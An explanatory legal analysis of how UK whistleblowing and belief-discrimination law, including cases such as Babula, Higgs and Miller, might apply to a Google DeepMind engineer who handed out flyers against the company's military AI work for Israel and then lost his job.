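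An employment tribunal may not have to settle any of this. In Babula v Waltham Forest College (2007), a lecturer reported what he took to be another lecturer's criminal incitement of hatred. The Court of Appeal held that a whistleblower can be wrong about the law as well as the facts and still be protected, as long as the belief was reasonable. The tribunal could therefore ask whether a research engineer in 2025 could reasonably have thought that Google had a legal duty of this kind. Google could reply that the Convention's first article plainly addresses states. The engineer could point out that a UN expert had named Google's parent company in a report on the "economy of genocide", and that international law specialists had discussed in the press whether Google might be liable.

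He might also avoid the problem by relying on other kinds of wrongdoing. The Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *protected disclosure* lists a criminal offence and danger to an individual's health or safety, as well as breach of a legal obligation. Neither of the first two requires Google itself to have had a duty under the Convention. A report that Google's services were helping an army to endanger civilians could qualify on safety grounds without mentioning genocide. Foxglove's summary mentions only the duty to prevent genocide, but the claim itself may include more.

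### Why the dropped pledge is harder to fit

Google wrote the 2018 pledge for itself and had reserved the right to change it, so removing it broke no obvious law. In Eiger Securities v Korshunova (2016), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a tribunal must identify a legal obligation, and that an employer can act immorally or against guidance without breaching one.

The rule about reasonable mistakes does not help the engineer much. He and his fellow petitioners asked Google to reverse a policy decision, and there is no sign that they thought the decision itself was illegal. The petition also expressed a view about what Google should do, which is hard to describe as information about wrongdoing.

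A worker may also report a breach that is "likely" to happen, so he could argue that Google dropped the pledge because it planned work that would break the law. He would need more than the new AI Principles to support this, since they still refer to international law and human rights. An email linking the change to particular sales to the Israeli military would be stronger than one that only regretted the loss of the pledge, but it would be much the same disclosure as his complaint about Israeli forces.

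A whistleblower could also allege that Google misled investors about its principles, as a former employee did in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The engineer is not known to have made a similar allegation.

### Flyers to people who are not the employer

Whether the flyers were protected disclosures depends partly on who received them. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker can make a protected disclosure to the employer, legal advisers, ministers, certain regulators and some others, but an ordinary colleague does not count as the employer. The engineer says he was trying to alert "colleagues and management", and managers presumably saw flyers in their offices, but a tribunal might regard the colleagues as his real audience.

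The Act allows disclosures to other people under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are "substantially true", must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally the worker must also meet a further condition, such as having already told the employer substantially the same thing. The engineer might meet that condition if his earlier posts and emails reached managers. No further condition applies where the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", which genocide would certainly be.

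The flyer's wording matters more under these stricter rules. It stated that Google "provides military AI to forces committing genocide", so he would need reasonable grounds for believing that each part was substantially true. The phrase "military AI" is ambiguous. It could hurt his case if he meant AI built for war, because there was little evidence of that, but less so if he meant commercial AI supplied to an army. The flyer's other line, "Is your paycheck worth this?", disclosed no information, although a tribunal could read it together with the statement.

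He kept the flyers inside the company, which would help his case. Under the Act, whether a disclosure was reasonable depends partly on who received it, and telling colleagues does an employer less damage than telling a newspaper. Google might argue that researchers were the wrong people to tell because they had no power over a cloud contract. He could answer that they were improving models that Google sells, and that staff protest had helped persuade Google in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract.

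Even if the flyers qualify, Google could argue that it objected to how he distributed them. In Kong v Gulf International Bank (2022), an auditor made protected disclosures, but the bank dismissed her over the way she had questioned a colleague's professional competence. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank's reason was separate from what she had disclosed. Tribunals examine such explanations carefully because almost any employer could offer one.

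DeepMind's non-disparagement clause could not legally prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, because a contract term has no effect to the extent that it would do so. The clause could still discourage employees who are unsure whether what they want to say would be protected.

### Is opposition to complicity in war crimes a protected belief?

The Equality Act 2010 bars employers from treating someone less favourably because of a religious or philosophical belief. The engineer relies on the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and this claim does not depend on any breach of law by Google.

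Tribunals apply five tests from Grainger v Nicholson, a case about an executive's belief in man-made climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026) sets them out:

- the person must genuinely hold the belief
- it must be a belief, and not an opinion based on the information currently available
- it must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour
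- it must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance
- it must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights

These requirements are modest. The last one excludes only beliefs comparable to Nazism or support for extreme violence, and opposition to war crimes is plainly not comparable to either. The subject is weighty, and the belief is easy to understand even though people disagree about what makes someone complicit. The engineer's protests are evidence that he holds it sincerely. Google might question his sincerity because he stayed in the job while believing the company was complicit, but many people with strong convictions try to change an organisation before they leave it.

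The wording of his belief matters under the second test. "Google is helping Israel commit genocide" is a conclusion he might abandon if the evidence changed, while "No one should be complicit in war crimes" is a moral principle he would still hold. He has chosen to rely on the principle, which is therefore easier to defend, but he has to show that his flyers expressed it.

Google could argue that nobody at the company disagrees that complicity in war crimes is wrong and that the dispute is about facts, but sharing a belief is no defence to discriminating against someone for it. The courts ask whether there is a sufficiently close and direct connection between the belief and what the person said or did. The connection seems strong for the flyers, because someone who thinks that nobody should be complicit will naturally want to apply this to their employer. It is weaker for the petition about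 the pledge, which did not follow from the belief alone, because a person can oppose all complicity in war crimes and still think that Google should build weapons for lawful use. The worker could say that he wanted the pledge back as a safeguard against complicity.

The flyer's statement about military AI better supports a whistleblowing claim because it is the part most like a disclosure of information. The question about the paycheck discloses no information, but it better supports a belief discrimination claim because it expresses the belief quite directly.

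### Holding a belief and expressing it badly

An employer may sometimes object to how an employee expresses a protected belief. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025). Kristie Higgs, a Christian who worked at the school, lost her job after sharing Facebook posts against teaching about gender fluidity and same-sex marriage. The school said the posts were offensive and could damage its reputation.

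The judges held that an employer discriminates unlawfully if it dismisses someone only for expressing a protected belief that it dislikes or fears will offend others. The dismissal is lawful if the employer could justifiably object to how the employee expressed the belief and dismissal was a proportionate response. Higgs won because the posts, though provocative, did not express hatred or disgust, few people could see them, and she had worked there for six years without complaint. There was also no reason to think she had expressed her views at work.

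That last fact makes Higgs an imperfect precedent for the engineer, who distributed his flyers in the office, but the case helps him on another point. According to Cloisters' *Manifestation of belief*, a summary by a set of barristers' chambers, the original tribunal ruled against Higgs because readers might have concluded that she was homophobic or transphobic. The appeal judges rejected that approach because the question was how the school had reacted to the beliefs she actually held. Google would face the same difficulty if it argued that readers of the flyer might think its author was hostile to Jewish people.

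The Miller case is closer in subject. David Miller, a sociology professor at Bristol, believes that Zionism is inherently racist and ought to be opposed. The university dismissed him in October 2021 over a speech, a comment to a newspaper and an email to a student journalist. He had attacked Zionism in them and described Jewish student groups as part of an Israeli lobbying campaign.

In August 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld his win. It found that the university had dismissed him both for his statements about Zionism and for his comments about students. The original tribunal had found nothing objectionable in how he expressed his belief about Zionism. Because that expression was a material part of the university's reason, the dismissal was discriminatory, and the judges did not need to ask whether it was proportionate. They added that it would have been disproportionate anyway,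 because the university could have given him a warning.

The tribunal halved Miller's unfair dismissal compensation because his comments about students were blameworthy and separate from the belief he had relied on. Employers can still discipline conduct that is separate from a belief, but Dickinson points out in *The Miller judgment draws its line through students* that a dismissal is unlawful if even one of the reasons for it is the protected belief.

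### How the flyers compare

If Google did dismiss the engineer, the tribunal would have to find out what Google's managers objected to. According to Foxglove, HR gave him the impression that it discouraged "any communication" about either of his grievances. If managers objected to any communication on these subjects, they objected to what he said, not just how he said it. If he proves that this objection was a real part of the reason for his dismissal, he can rely on Miller, and Google would have great difficulty defending the dismissal as proportionate.

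Google's best defence would be that it would have accepted the same opinion expressed in another way. Courts use a list of factors to judge whether an employer responded proportionately to the way a worker expressed an opinion. The table applies the most relevant factors to what the public knows about the flyers.

| Factor | In the engineer's favour | In Google's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Political speech, which the courts protect strongly | Stated as fact that forces Google supplies were committing genocide, which no court had found |
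| Tone | No insult to any person, religion or nationality | The question about pay could seem to accuse every reader |
| Extent | Printed flyers and posters inside the company | He repeated it after HR had spoken to him |
| Audience | Adult colleagues, who could ignore the flyer or argue | People at work, some of whom may have had ties to Israel |
| Effect on the business | No reports of disruption | Google may have had complaints that it has not disclosed |
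| Power | No reported authority over his readers | None apparent |
| Milder measures | Google could have given a formal warning | The HR meetings may have served as one |

Google might object to tone, as Bristol did when its dismissal letter called Miller's phrase "racist foreign regime" "inflammatory and unnecessarily aggressive". It could cite its rule against "aggressive language", which Sofia Liguori told Breese moderators had applied to some of her posts. The Miller judgment suggests that an employer cannot make an unwelcome belief objectionable just by calling the words aggressive. But Miller was an academic speaking about his field, and the tribunal thought that a university should tolerate more criticism than other employers. A technology company can reasonably expect to keep campaigns out of its offices, at least if it applies the same rule to every cause.

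The flyer's paycheck question is the part most like Miller's comments about students, because it is about the readers rather than the employer's conduct. Google could argue that the engineer was free to condemn complicity without mentioning his colleagues' salaries. But the engineer believes that "no one" should be complicit, which includes his colleagues, whereas students were not part of the belief Miller relied on. Asking colleagues to examine their consciences is also much milder than telling the public that students are serving a foreign government.

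An employer that restricts the expression of a belief must also rely on a contract or policy precise enough for employees to foresee the consequences, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal explains. A written ban on leaflets in the office would be enough if Google enforced it, but a "strong impression" from a meeting might not be. The vagueness of HR's message makes it harder for the engineer to prove that Google tried to silence him, but it could also make it harder for Google to show that he broke a rule.

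### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Court decisions in 2025 and 2026 strengthened the engineer's position. In June 2025, a few months before he lost his job, the Supreme Court refused to hear the school's appeal against Higgs, according to the BBC's *School cannot take sacked teacher to Supreme Court*. The Miller appeal judgment of August 2026, which employment tribunals have to follow, also confirmed that a belief can qualify for protection even if it is political. The rule about objectionable expression could still change, because Bristol formally argued that Higgs was wrongly decided to keep the point open for a higher court.

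Recent legislation helps him less. The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law in December 2025, after his job had ended. It reduces the service required for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim to six months and removes the cap on compensation, but only for dismissals from January 2027. Since April 2026, the whistleblowing rules have expressly covered reports of sexual harassment. None of these changes creates a right to object to an employer's customers or requires a company to keep a voluntary ethical promise.

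### What evidence could decide it

The engineer's best case is that he told his employer and colleagues about a risk of complicity in terrible crimes, that HR tried to stop him because of the subject, and that Google pushed him out when he continued. He would point out that he blocked no doors and interrupted nobody. Google's best case is that he resigned. Alternatively, it could argue that he kept distributing accusatory material at work after managers asked him to stop, and that it would have treated anyone handing out flyers about another cause the same way.

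The first thing to check is the record of how his job ended. A signed resignation letter would badly damage his dismissal claims, unless he could show that Google had forced him to write it. An email from HR telling him that Google was treating his conduct as a resignation would help him.

HR's notes of the meetings would be the best evidence of whether Google objected to the topic, the wording or the act of leafleting, though the decision-maker's testimony could matter as much. In the Miller case, the dean who dismissed him accepted under cross-examination that she would not have found gross misconduct if he had linked students to their cause in a pro-Zionist context. A Google manager might be asked a similar question about a flyer praising the company's work for Israel, or one asking colleagues whether their pay was worth the harm to the climate.

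The tribunal would also need the complete flyers, posts and emails, with their dates and recipients. For the whistleblowing claims, these would show what information he disclosed, and to whom, before Google acted. A detailed email to a senior manager a few weeks before he left could help him more than hundreds of flyers.

The tribunal could reach different results on different claims. It could find that the flyers were not protected disclosures but that Google discriminated against him for the belief behind them. It could also find a dismissal unfair because Google skipped a proper procedure, while rejecting his account of why the company dismissed him. If he wins on unfair dismissal but the tribunal thinks he was partly to blame, it can reduce his compensation, as happened to Miller.
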